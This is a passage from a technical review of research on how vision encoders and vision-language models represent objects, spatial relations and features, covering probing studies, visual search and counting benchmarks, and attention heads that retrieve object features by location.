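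In BLIP, a model that writes captions, linear probes identified the main object about equally well from the [CLS] token (91 percent) and from the average of the object's own patches (92 percent). They identified the secondary object less accurately from the [CLS] token (66 percent) than from the object's patches (81 percent). Most of the other encoders showed the same pattern, but in the larger CLIP model, object information was more accessible in the [CLS] token than in the patches.

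Prominence also affected the patches. When BLIP's caption left out the secondary object, accuracy fell from 96 to 79 percent for the [CLS] token and from 99 to 82 percent for the object's patches. Objects that captions leave out may be smaller or partly hidden, so the training objective may not be the only cause.

The patches on one object also contain information about the other. In CLIP's last layer, the main object's class could be predicted from patches on the secondary object with 88 percent accuracy (chance is 50 percent), and the secondary object's class from patches on the main object with 60 percent accuracy (chance is 25 percent). Khajuria and colleagues call this entanglement. Among the nine encoders, which is a small sample, those with more entanglement tended to lose more accuracy on objects that captions did not mention ($r = 0.74$).

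Uselis and colleagues found that DINOv2's vector for a two-object scene, like CLIP's, is roughly the sum of two object vectors. The object vectors can come from pictures of one object alone. When they swapped such a vector into CLIP's vector for a two-object CLEVR scene, the result matched the intended scene 97 percent of the time.

This additive structure helps explain what happens in crowded images. Suppose a scene vector is the sum of $n$ object vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another. Its cosine similarity to each of them is

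$$\cos\left(u_1 + \dots + u_n,\ u_k\right) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The similarity is 0.71 with two objects and 0.35 with eight, although every object is still fully present in the sum. Real object vectors overlap, but similarity in CLIP also falls as objects are added. *Is CLIP ideal?* reports that once an image has more than six to eight objects, its vector is about as close to the objects' labels as the vector of random noise is. An object is then hard to find by matching its name, but a trained probe may still detect it, as Koishigarina and colleagues found with crowded CLEVR scenes.

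An object's position in the frame may also affect how strongly CLIP represents it. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) breaks CLIP's image vector down into a weighted mix of word vectors. In one example, "dog" had a high weight when the dog was in the centre of the picture but not when it was at the edge. The paper gives similar examples for other objects, but they can't establish how often this happens.

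### Left, right and depth

The order in which vectors are added doesn't affect their sum, so adding a vector for "cup" to a vector for "plate" gives the same result whichever object is on the left in the image. The image vector can encode the arrangement only if the object vectors change with position or the encoder adds something to represent the relation.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, looked for this information in ten image-text encoders. Mirroring a photograph swaps left and right, so they compared the image vector $z(I)$ with the vector of the mirrored photograph, $z(FI)$, and isolated the part that reverses:

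$$z^-(I) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(I) - z(FI)\right)$$

If a photograph has the vector (3, 1) and its mirror image has (3, −1), then $z^-$ is (0, 1). The first component is 3 in both vectors, so it can't help tell the two images apart.

On clean photographs of two objects, linear probes on $z^-$ identified left and right with 77 to 99 percent accuracy, depending on the encoder. Probes on the ordinary image vector reached 65 to 94 percent, which is a better measure of what a single vector makes accessible, because computing $z^-$ requires encoding a second image. When the encoders had to match a caption to either a photograph or its mirror image, they chose correctly 47 to 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. A search through a million captions for a better-worded pair still left nine of the ten encoders near chance.

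These results resemble Koishigarina and colleagues' finding about colours, where the image vector contained the information but the comparison with the caption did not use it. A second experiment weakens this parallel. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou pasted two objects onto a plain background and swapped their positions. Probes on the image vector could almost always identify whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but in nine of the ten encoders they could barely identify which object was where.

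The difference may arise because only one of the two objects moves between the left and right versions of the photographs, so a probe could succeed by detecting which side of the frame is occupied. In the pasted images, the same two positions are always occupied. The result on the photographs is therefore weaker evidence that the image vector represents a relation between two particular objects.

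The patch embeddings did retain the relation. Read together, they identified all four arrangements of the pasted objects (left, right, above and below) with 81 to 99 percent accuracy. In cluttered COCO photographs, the image vector again performed near chance, while a method based on the patches reached 72 to 75 percent. The method averages the patch features, weighted by their coordinates, and has no trained weights, so its success can't be due to a powerful probe. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou added the result to a search index of 118,287 images, accuracy at ranking the correct left-right arrangement above the reverse rose from 51–53 percent to 81–96 percent.

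Studies disagree about which encoders represent direction best. *Sophon* (2026) reports that linear probes on the middle layers of DINOv2 and SigLIP reached about 85 percent, the same as CLIP. *SpaRRTa* (Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) found that self-supervised encoders consistently did better than supervised and image-text ones. Its task was harder in some respects, because it used realistic computer-generated scenes and included "in front" and "behind" as well as left and right. In one version, the probe had to give the direction from the viewpoint of a person in the scene instead of the camera. Even the best encoders had difficulty with that version and with clutter. The study also found that the patches contained most of the spatial information and that pooling them into one vector obscured it.

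Telling front from behind requires some information about depth. Zhan and colleagues' probes could order well-separated regions by depth using features from either CLIP or DINOv2. *Parsing Visual Latents for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (2026) cites several other studies that recovered depth or surface orientation from frozen encoders, including one that read coarse depth from CLIP without training a probe. The paper notes that these results don't establish whether a vision-language model can use the information to answer questions.

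### Comparing one object with another

Some relations depend on what the objects are like rather than where they are. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, fine-tuned encoders on two tasks that involve such relations. In the first, the network had to decide whether two small shapes in an image matched in both colour and shape. In the second, it saw two pairs of shapes and had to decide whether both pairs showed the same relation, meaning that either both pairs matched or neither did. CLIP and DINOv2 scored at least 98 percent on both tasks.

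In CLIP's early layers, patches attended mostly to other patches on the same object. Around layers 5 and 6 of 12, they attended more to the other object in the pair, and in the second task, attention between the pairs peaked in later layers. Lepori and colleagues describe this as a perceptual stage followed by a relational stage. The attention patterns alone are weak evidence that the first stage groups patches by object, because each shape covered a block of only four patches, and a head that attended to close neighbours would produce a similar pattern.

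Interventions gave stronger evidence. In the early layers, when the researchers replaced only the part of an object's embedding that represented its colour, and not its shape, the network's answer changed as expected. At layer 5, they found one direction for "same" and one for "different". Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair made the network treat it as mismatched, whatever its colours and shapes. Adding the direction that already applied had little effect. In later layers, a probe could still read the relation, but changing the relation no longer reliably changed the answer, probably because the network had already used it.

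To study failures, Lepori and colleagues trained networks from random weights on a limited set of colour-shape combinations. They then tried two additions to the training. One made colour and shape readable from separate parts of each embedding. The other encouraged attention to go first within objects, then between objects, then between pairs. The table gives accuracy on new images:

| Addition to training | Comparing two objects (%) | Comparing two pairs (%) |
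|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 50.1 |
| Separate colour and shape | 94.6 | 54.4 |
| Ordered attention | 93.9 | 50.1 |
| Both | Not reported | 94.1 |

Encouraging the right order of comparisons did not improve performance on the harder task without good object representations. Separating colour and shape was not enough either. With both additions, accuracy on colour-shape combinations missing from training was still only 77.4 percent.

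But encoders can also solve the task without a clear two-stage sequence, as the pretrained DINO and MAE encoders did when they scored 87.7 and 93.4 percent on pairs. The sequence also doesn't guarantee that the skill will transfer. CLIP and DINOv2 both had the two stages, but on realistic images of objects on a table, CLIP judged sameness correctly 93.9 percent of the time and DINOv2 only 48.0 percent.

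Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, found a similar order in complete vision-language models. They gave an invented name to two images with a shared pattern, such as small-large-small, and asked the models which of two new images had the same name. One repeated the pattern with new objects, and the other reused the old objects in a different pattern. GPT-5.4 always chose the image with the same pattern, while GPT-5.4-mini chose it 32 percent of the time, or 83 percent when told to reason step by step. In the open models, early layers gave similar representations to images that shared objects, and later layers gave similar representations to images that shared a pattern. These were layers of the language model, which has to compare the separate images, so the study doesn't show that the encoder represents the pattern.

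### Surroundings and the kind of place

Patches share information across objects, and this may also tie an object's representation to its usual surroundings. The clearest case so far of objects in unlikely places is Ranasinghe and colleagues' waterbird test, in which CLIP recognised far fewer of the birds on land than on water. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) maps which parts of an image CLIP responds to for a given word. The response to "boat" included the surroundings, and the response to "cat" included a dog in the same picture. The paper concludes from only a handful of examples that CLIP encodes a prominent object together with its context.

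Sensitivity to arrangement may reduce this dependence. Across Doshi and colleagues' 86 networks, those with higher configural shape scores relied more on the object than on the background when classifying photographs ($r = 0.76$). A standard measure of preference for shape over texture was a much weaker predictor ($r = 0.32$). Networks that are better overall may do well on both tests, so the correlation doesn't show that one ability produces the other.

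There is much less evidence on scene category. None of these experiments used a probe trained to identify the kind of place, such as a kitchen or a street, from the [CLS] token or the patches. Even a successful probe might recognise a kitchen only by its oven, so the test would need rooms with the same objects in different layouts. The waterbird result is also limited because it measures whether CLIP names the bird correctly, not how the bird's patch embeddings change. One could measure such changes directly by pasting the same boat into a harbour and a street and comparing its patch embeddings at each layer.

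## Search, counting and description in crowded scenes

A vision-language model can fail to use information its encoder contains. Many such failures occur in crowded images whose objects share colours or shapes. In 2024, leading models missed a green L among red Ls and green Ts, miscounted six circles, and gave one object's colour to another. The best newer models rarely make the first two mistakes, but they still miscount objects in dense photographs.

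### Searching for one feature or two

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a version of Treisman and Gelade's search task. In feature search, the models had to decide whether an image of red circles also contained a green one. In conjunction search, they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone identified the target. Each image had 4 to 50 distractors (objects other than the target), and half of the images had no target.

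All four models were perfect at feature search, regardless of the number of distractors. In conjunction search, their accuracy was about 90 percent with five objects and dropped substantially as the number of objects grew. The pattern was the same in computer-generated scenes of solid objects.

People show a similar pattern when they have no time to inspect the items one by one. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models, like people in a hurry, process all the objects at once and therefore confuse their features. The comparison is loose, because the study didn't test people on the search task, and its prompt told the models to describe each shape before answering, which a person would do by inspecting the items one by one.

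*I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison between GPT-4o and people, using 90 participants who saw each display only briefly. The task was to say which quarter of an image contained a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s. When the target had a unique colour, GPT-4o was right 85 percent of the time, and its accuracy did not change with the number of distractors, up to 99. When all the digits had the same colour, its accuracy fell as distractors were added. Training it on 100 or 1,000 examples of this version helped, even on displays with more distractors than any in the training set, but the task remained harder than finding a unique colour.

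In a much larger study, *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 people and three small models the same displays of 4 to 256 items. The displays that people found hard were mostly hard for the models too, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between human and model error rates. This could simply mean that some displays are harder for any viewer.

People and models differed more when the target was absent. People usually took longer on these displays and made fewer errors, while the models often favoured one answer. When they had to find a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares, the models were wrong on at most 9 percent of displays that contained it, but on more than half of the largest displays that didn't. When only surface texture distinguished the target, the bias reversed. In the largest displays, the models missed about half of the targets but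 almost never reported one that wasn't there. A high score on one kind of display may therefore reflect only a preference for "yes" or "no".

### Counting beyond five

Campbell and colleagues also asked models to count between 1 and 20 objects. Accuracy was very high for up to five objects and dropped sharply starting at six. People can judge the number of objects at a glance for sets of up to roughly four to six, and need to count larger sets one by one.

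The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. The researchers attribute this to interference between representations, which are most similar when the objects are identical. But feature binding errors can't explain a wrong count of identical objects, because exchanging features between two red squares changes nothing. To count the squares, the model has to keep them separate, which is closer to patch grouping than to feature binding. The prompt also asked for a description of each object, which may have made distinctive objects easier to count, because a model can more easily track which objects it has described if no two are alike.

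### How a feature triplet invites an error

For scene description, Campbell and colleagues measured how likely each scene was to cause binding errors by counting its feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet because two are green and two are triangles.

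Suppose a model detects all the features in a scene with a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, but loses track of which object each feature came from. It has green twice, yellow once, an X once and a triangle twice. These features also fit a yellow X and two green triangles, so the model may report a yellow X, although the image contains none.

The number of triplets can vary while the number of objects stays the same. If the fourth object is a red circle, the scene still has one triplet, but if it is a yellow circle, the scene has two, because the yellow circle forms another triplet with the two triangles.

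The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 solid ones. The score was the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's list into the correct one. Errors increased with both the number of triplets and the number of objects.

The result supports the idea that similar objects interfere with each other. A model that simply lost track of which features go together would find a green X, a yellow triangle and a red circle even harder than a triplet, because their colours and shapes can be combined in six ways instead of two. Triplets probably matter because objects that share a feature are easier to confuse when the model looks for one of them. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL's attention during search went mainly to distractors that shared a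 feature with the target.

Edit distance also counts a missing object as an error. Scenes with many triplets tend to have fewer distinct colours and shapes, so some of the extra errors may come from models overlooking similar objects rather than swapping their features.

### Shapes that touch or overlap

Some simple images cause errors even though there are no features to swap. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on seven tasks with lines, letters and basic shapes. The researchers expected people to score 100 percent. The models averaged 58 percent, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78 percent:

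| Task | Guessing (%) | Average of four models (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 33.3 | 56.8 | 75.4 |
| Tell whether two circles touch or overlap | 50.0 | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 5.8 | 79.4 | 87.9 |
| Count overlapping circles | 20.0 | 39.4 | 66.5 |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20.0 | 31.0 | 77.7 |
| Count nested squares | 25.0 | 75.0 | 92.1 |
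| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.6 | 47.4 | 74.3 |
| Count coloured paths between two stations | 33.3 | 48.9 | 58.2 |

All four models counted five overlapping circles correctly at least 83 percent of the time. With six circles, accuracy fell to nearly zero for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted six or more circles, it almost always answered "five", probably because the arrangement resembled the Olympic rings.

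Moving the overlapping shapes apart raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 66 to 100 percent on circles and from 78 to 100 percent on pentagons. The model could evidently count that high, so the overlap caused its errors. Longer reasoning didn't help at the time, as Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.8 percent on the whole set and its reasoning version scored 71.6 percent.

The encoders captured the information needed for the probed tasks, so the word "blind" in the paper's title is misleading. Linear probes on the encoders of two small open models, one using SigLIP and the other CLIP, solved the two-circle and line-crossing tasks with at least 99.47 percent accuracy. In the circled-letter task, the largest LLaVA-OneVision model did much better than the smallest, although both had the same encoder, so at least some of the errors came from the language model. The probed images contained only two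 circles or two lines, though, so the probe results may not apply to nine overlapping circles.

### Dividing a puzzle into separate images

If crowding causes these errors, showing a model fewer objects at a time should reduce them. *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023) reports an early sign of this from Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which a grid of figures follows a rule and one figure is missing. GPT-4V answered more reliably when it received the figures as separate images instead of one full page, though this was an informal observation based on examples.

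Campbell and colleagues measured the effect with a simpler puzzle. The model saw a pair of objects, such as two with the same shape but different colours, and had to choose which of two other pairs had the same relations. Showing each pair in a separate image raised GPT-4V's score from 91 to 99 percent, and its accuracy at listing all the features from 85 to 100 percent.

Crowding doesn't explain every failure. Gemini Ultra 1.5 listed every feature correctly in both versions but solved only 56 percent of the puzzles with one image and 60 percent with separate images, so its main difficulty was probably comparing the relations. Separate images may also help by giving each object more patches, which would add detail without changing how the model binds features.

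Replacing pictures with words is a stronger test of whether a model can do the reasoning. In *VisRes Bench* (2025), accuracy on one level of grid puzzles was 50 percent with pictures and 85 percent when text such as "3 blue globes" described each cell. That fits the conclusion of *How Far Are We from Intelligent Visual Deductive Reasoning?* (2024) that perception is the limiting factor on Raven's matrices. But low image resolution may be part of the problem, since raising it from 512 to 1,024 pixels improved accuracy on *VisRes Bench*'s basic perceptual tasks by 11.3 points.

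### Adding numbered lines to the image

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, tried to get a similar benefit from a single image. They drew three evenly spaced horizontal lines across it, numbered the four bands from top to bottom, and told the model to scan the image band by band. The method needs no extra training and uses only one request to the model.

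They scored search by combining accuracy on images with the target, $V$, and without it, $A$:

$$H = \frac{2VA}{V + A}$$

A model that always answers "absent" is right half the time, but its $H$ is zero because $V$ is zero. The table gives average results on flat coloured shapes, with 20 to 50 objects for search and 10 to 20 for the other tasks. For description, a lower edit distance is better:

| Model | Search, $H$: before → after | Counting (%): before → after | Description, edit distance: before → after |
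|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.73 | 12.0 → 38.8 | 1.94 → 1.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 → 0.66 | 8.5 → 10.7 | 3.01 → 2.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.00 → 0.02 | 6.3 → 19.1 | 3.65 → 4.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.30 → 0.40 | 5.8 → 40.8 | 8.12 → 7.39 |

Search improved clearly in three models but barely changed in Llama 4 Scout, whose descriptions became worse. Gains were smaller on photographs, where GPT-4o's counting accuracy rose from 29.8 to 35.7 percent but Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 18.9 to 17.3 percent.

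Qwen2.5-VL's large gain in counting flat shapes may not reflect careful counting. With the lines, it was right 45, 59 and 77 percent of the time for 12, 16 and 20 objects, which divide evenly into four bands, but only 13 and 10 percent of the time for 14 and 18. The model may have treated every band as holding the same number of objects, which would give the right total for 12, 16 and 20 even if the objects were unevenly spread. This explanation is only a possibility, because it doesn't fit the model's 41 percent accuracy with ten objects.

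In further tests with GPT-4o, numbering the bands mattered for counting. On one test set, numbered bands raised accuracy from 16.9 percent without lines to 31.6 percent, while unnumbered bands raised it only to 19.1 percent. Vertical columns and a full grid gave almost no gain. For search, all these divisions helped, and columns did slightly better than numbered bands (0.76 and 0.73, compared with 0.48 without lines). Dividing the image may be enough for finding one object, while counting also requires keeping track of which parts are done. On all the tasks, the lines worked better than asking GPT-4o to think step by step about the unmarked image.

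### Which failures remain in 2026

By mid-2026, the strongest models had largely overcome earlier models' failure at conjunction search, at least on moderately crowded displays. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o scored 50 percent, which is chance, and o4-mini scored 54 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored 98 percent. Each request contained one image and a short question, and the models could reason before answering but could not crop or zoom.

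GPT-5.5 used more reasoning tokens (units of text produced before the answer) as the number of letters grew, much as people take more time. It used about 5 more tokens per extra letter when the target was present and about 3 when it was absent. People show the opposite pattern, taking about 9 more milliseconds per extra item when the target is present and 26 when it is absent. The model may have used the extra tokens to confirm a target it had already found.

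Claude Opus 4.8 found a black T among black Ls without error while producing only three or four tokens per image. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) attributes many failures of vision-language models to a lack of step-by-step visual processing. Claude's success shows that a model doesn't always need to write out such steps to search a crowded display, though its layers might perform several steps internally.

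When asked whether any bar was tilted in images of only vertical bars, Claude often reported one that wasn't there and answered correctly on just 51 of 100 images. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on this task, but it used far more reasoning than it did to rule out a vertical bar among tilted ones.

Wick also found that both models counted the Ts among many Ls with at least 96 percent accuracy. But no image had more than four Ts, so this didn't test the earlier drop in accuracy beyond five objects.

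Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, did test larger numbers. They gave nine models images of dots and two sets of photographs, and counted only exact answers as correct. They also tried a version in which the models could place numbered tags on objects, enlarge parts of the image, grey out counted objects and add a coordinate grid. Results for six of the models were:

| Model | Dots, up to 60 (%) | Photographs, 2–10 objects (%) | Photographs, 8–80 objects (%) | Photographs, 8–80 objects, with tools (%) |
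|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100.0 | 88.9 | 52.0 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 92.2 | 51.0 | 49.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 24.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 48.0 | 65.6 | 25.0 | 26.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.0 | 66.7 | 12.0 | 8.0 |

The best models no longer show the limit of about five objects, but some others still do. Both Gemini models stayed at or above 80 percent accuracy up to about 150 dots. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL 32B stayed above that level only up to seven dots, and Grok 4.20 only up to three.

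Models that count dots almost perfectly still score only near 50 percent on dense photographs, although the test is strict, since an answer of 79 is wrong if there are 80 objects. The tools mostly failed to help, but they did raise Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on the less crowded photographs from 65.6 to 78.9 percent. The tags also showed that in dense scenes the models mainly left objects out. Pointing to objects may work better when a model is trained to do it, as Haputhanthri and colleagues found with smaller models.

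The newest models count well in practical photographs. Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, tests this in its *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026) with questions such as how many capsules remain in a blister pack. At low reasoning effort in November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.3 percent and GPT-6.2 Sol 88.3 percent. Longer reasoning raised GPT-6.2 Sol's score to 90.1 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8 percent at high effort, compared with 86.5 percent at low effort in Roboflow's *Vision Evals*. The published scores are consistent with a set of 74 images, so a difference of one or two points is about one image.

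These scores are much higher than those on the dense photographs, but the tests aren't directly comparable. Roboflow's sample questions have answers between 4 and 22, while the hardest photographs that Jia and colleagues used contain 80 objects. *UNICBench* (2026) tested 21 models on over 5,000 images and also found that they did well on simple counting but much worse on harder questions.

A model that counts well may still fail to locate each object. Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-6 Astra* reports an object-detection test in which models must draw a labelled box around each object. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1 percent at low effort and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.4 percent. Detection and counting tests don't measure whether a model assigns one object's colour to another. Nobody appears to have repeated the feature-triplet test on the GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 models, so it is unclear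 how often they still make that error in crowded scenes.

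## How the language model looks up an object's features

To name the colour of a circle, a vision-language model has to find the circle among hundreds of visual tokens and take the colour from there, not from the square beside it. Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, argue that the language model first computes where the object is, then uses that location to retrieve the object's features. On this account, many binding errors begin when the model fails to compute the location clearly.

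### Finding the location before the features

The researchers showed models a picture of several coloured shapes and a sentence that described all but one of them. For a picture of an orange triangle and a purple triangle, the sentence might be "There is an orange triangle and a", which the model should complete with "purple triangle". A model that represented only how often each feature occurs in the picture could answer correctly by subtracting the features already mentioned, so a correct answer alone doesn't show how the model found it.

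Assouel and colleagues attribute the answer to three groups of attention heads in the language model. At the words "orange triangle", ID retrieval heads match the description to the patches that fit it and copy that object's location. At the last word of the sentence, ID selection heads compute the location of the object the sentence has not yet mentioned. Feature retrieval heads then attend to the patches at that location and copy their colour and shape.

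The paper calls the location code a position ID. It works like an entry in a book's index, which gives the page but not the text on it. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2023 that text-only language models use similar codes to track which attribute belongs to which thing. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had also proposed that people use visual indices of this kind.

The researchers first compared the model's activity across many arrangements of the same shapes. For each layer, they made a table of how similar the activity was in every pair of trials, then correlated it with two ideal tables. In the position table, similarity falls with the distance $D$ between the two target objects' locations:

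$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{D}{D_{\max}}$$

In the feature table, two targets score 1 if they share both colour and shape, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. If a layer represented only location, a red circle at the top left would produce nearly the same activity as a blue square at the top left.

In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model has 28 layers, activity at the words for an already described object matched the position table best in layers 14 to 17. At the last word, activity matched the position table best in layers 18 to 21 and the feature table best in layers 23 to 26. This order fits the proposed account, but it doesn't show that the later layers use the location to find the features.

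### Inserting activity from a second image

To test for a causal role, Assouel and colleagues took one head's output while the model processed a second image and inserted it into the processing of the first. They measured the effect with this score:

$$s = \left(M(c^*)[a^*] - M(c^*)[a]\right) - \left(M(c)[a^*] - M(c)[a]\right)$$

Here $M(c)[a]$ is the model's score for the original answer $a$ in run $c$, $c^*$ is the same run with the inserted output, and $a^*$ is the answer the insertion should produce. Suppose the model originally scores "purple" at 6 and "orange" at 2. If the insertion changes these scores to 4 and 5, then $s = (5 - 4) - (2 - 6) = 5$.

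Suppose the orange triangle is on the left in the first image and on the right in the second, where the purple triangle is on the left. The sentence mentions the orange triangle both times, so the correct answer is always "purple". If a head's output at the last word in the second run carries the location "left", inserting it into the first run should make the model answer "orange", because the orange triangle is on the left in the first image. A head that carried the target's colour would not have this effect, because the target is purple in both images.

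The researchers use the same pair of images to identify the ID retrieval heads, but insert the output at the words "orange triangle". The model should then treat the right-hand object as already described and again answer "orange". For feature retrieval heads, they use a second image with the same layout but a pink triangle in place of the purple one. Inserting the output at the last word should then make the model answer "pink".

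In Qwen2-VL-7B, the ID retrieval heads were mainly in layers 12 to 16, the ID selection heads in layers 18 and 19, and the feature retrieval heads in layers 20 to 27. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025), the first version of the study, located heads only at the last word and gave slightly different ranges, with index heads in layers 18 to 21 and retrieval heads in layers 21 to 27.

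In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found the same order in this model with a different test. They used pictures of three coloured squares and replaced all the activity at the last word, one layer at a time. In their example, the original answer was red, and the inserted activity came from a question about the third square in another picture, where that square was black. Replacing activity at layers up to 19 did not change the answer. At layers 20 to 22, the model answered blue, the colour of the third square in the original picture, and at later layers it answered black. The model had therefore computed "third square" before it retrieved a colour.

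### Swapping the keys of two objects

If feature retrieval heads find an object by its location, the keys of its patches must contain a location code that the head's query can match. The first version of the study tested this by exchanging the codes of two objects. The researchers used pictures of four shapes in a 2 × 2 grid and asked for the colour of one of them. They averaged the difference between the keys at positions $A$ and $B$ over many pictures, so that the particular colours and shapes would largely cancel out, and then shifted the keys of both objects:

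$$D_{A \to B} = \mathbb{E}[k_B - k_A], \qquad k_A' = k_A + D_{A \to B}, \qquad k_B' = k_B - D_{A \to B}$$

Suppose the location part of a key is (1, 0) for the left object and (0, 1) for the right one. A query of (1, 0) gives the left object a score of 1 and the right object a score of 0. The right location part minus the left is (−1, 1). Adding this difference to the left object's key and subtracting it from the right object's key swaps the location parts, so the left object has (0, 1) and the right object has (1, 0). The same query now matches the right object, and the head copies that object's colour. The swap doesn't change the question or the values that contain the colours.

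When the researchers applied the swap from layer 21 onward, where they had found the retrieval heads, the model gave the other object's colour in 93 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the pair of positions. The swap was far less effective when applied only to the earlier layers or to all layers at once. This is strong evidence that Qwen2-VL-7B retrieves colours by location in these simple pictures. In the newer version, the researchers repeat the experiment with six models and report that the swap was highly effective in all of them.

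In the Qwen models, the location code depends on how the objects are arranged, and not only on a patch's fixed coordinates. Assouel and colleagues tested this by placing blocks of four shapes in different corners of a 3 × 3 grid, so that one object was always in the centre cell. That object was at the bottom right of one block and the top left of another. The Qwen models' activity followed the object's position within its block more closely than its position in the picture. The difference was less clear in the LLaVA models.

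### Other models, pictures and tasks

The researchers located the three groups of heads in seven models: Qwen2-VL, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision. They also edited the location codes in realistic computer-generated scenes of two coloured animals, in settings such as a beach or a museum. For every model and every group of heads, the edit made the model name the other animal's colour more than 79 percent of the time. The researchers tried many edit strengths and numbers of heads, and these results are for the best settings.

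Adding location codes from the sentence task also improved five models' answers to questions about spatial relations, such as the colour of the object directly left of another. This shows that the two tasks share a code, but not that the models got better at working out relations, since the added code presumably pointed to the correct object.

In a counting test with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, accuracy fell to zero when the researchers disabled the 250 highest-scoring of the model's 2,560 heads, but stayed close to 70 percent when they disabled the 500 lowest-scoring heads. The researchers had prompted the model to list the objects before counting them, so the task would require heads that retrieve features anyway. The lowest-scoring heads are also a weak comparison, since disabling the most influential tenth of all heads might damage many other abilities.

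*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) looked for heads that attend to an object while the model predicts a box around it. The small set of heads it found also affected answers about attributes, spatial relations and counts. This makes it more likely that models reuse a general mechanism for finding the part of an image that a text refers to.

### How shared features lead to errors

As the previous section described, vision-language models made more errors when objects shared colours and shapes. Assouel and colleagues compared two kinds of pictures, each with nine objects. In one kind, the objects combined three colours with three shapes, and in the other, every object had its own colour and shape. The location codes were weaker when objects shared features, both at the words describing an object and at the last word. This is probably because "red square" then partly matches every red object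 and every square, whereas "red" alone is enough to find the object when only one is red.

To examine how models represent such objects, Haputhanthri and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B one letter at a time, using four letters and four colours, and averaged the embeddings for each combination over 81 positions. If the model builds its code for a green T from shared codes for green and T, a green T should be moderately similar to a green L and a red T. If each combination has a separate code, a green T should be no more similar to a green L than to a red L. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the shared-code prediction and at 0.63 with the separate-code prediction.

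The second figure is about what a model with purely shared codes would get. If the shared-code pattern gives 1 to identical combinations, 0.5 to those sharing one feature and 0 to the rest, the two ideal patterns correlate with each other at 0.63. LLaVA-1.5 (0.83 and 0.56) and Gemma 3 (0.62 and 0.46) also fitted the shared-code pattern better.

Shared codes let a model recognise combinations it has rarely seen, but they also make similar objects easier to confuse. To test whether this affects attention, Haputhanthri and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL pictures with one target and 49 distractors. About a third of the distractors had the target's colour, a third had its shape, and a third had neither. Attention went mainly to the distractors that shared a feature with the target. The researchers conclude that interference from these distractors causes binding errors, but they didn't report whether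 the distractors received more attention on trials where the model answered wrongly. The model could also attend to them because checking objects that share a feature with the target is a sensible way to search.

There is better causal evidence from a repair that Assouel and colleagues tried. They recorded the ID selection heads' average output for each grid position in pictures with distinct features, then inserted it while the model processed pictures with shared features:

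| Model | Distinct features (%) | Shared features (%) | Shared features, repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.3 | 27.5 | 32.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 75.0 | 41.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2 | 69.0 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9 | 51.2 | 62.3 |

The repair closed between 11 and 50 percent of the gap. In the study's first version, a similar repair in Qwen2-VL-7B closed about half the gap in each of two tests, raising accuracy from 89 to 94 percent with nine objects and from 59 to 70 percent with 16. Unclear location codes therefore cause some of the errors. But the repair also gives the model the missing object's location, which is most of what the model has to work out. Much of the gap remains even with this help, so the model may also make errors when retrieving features from the right location, or the inserted codes may be imprecise.

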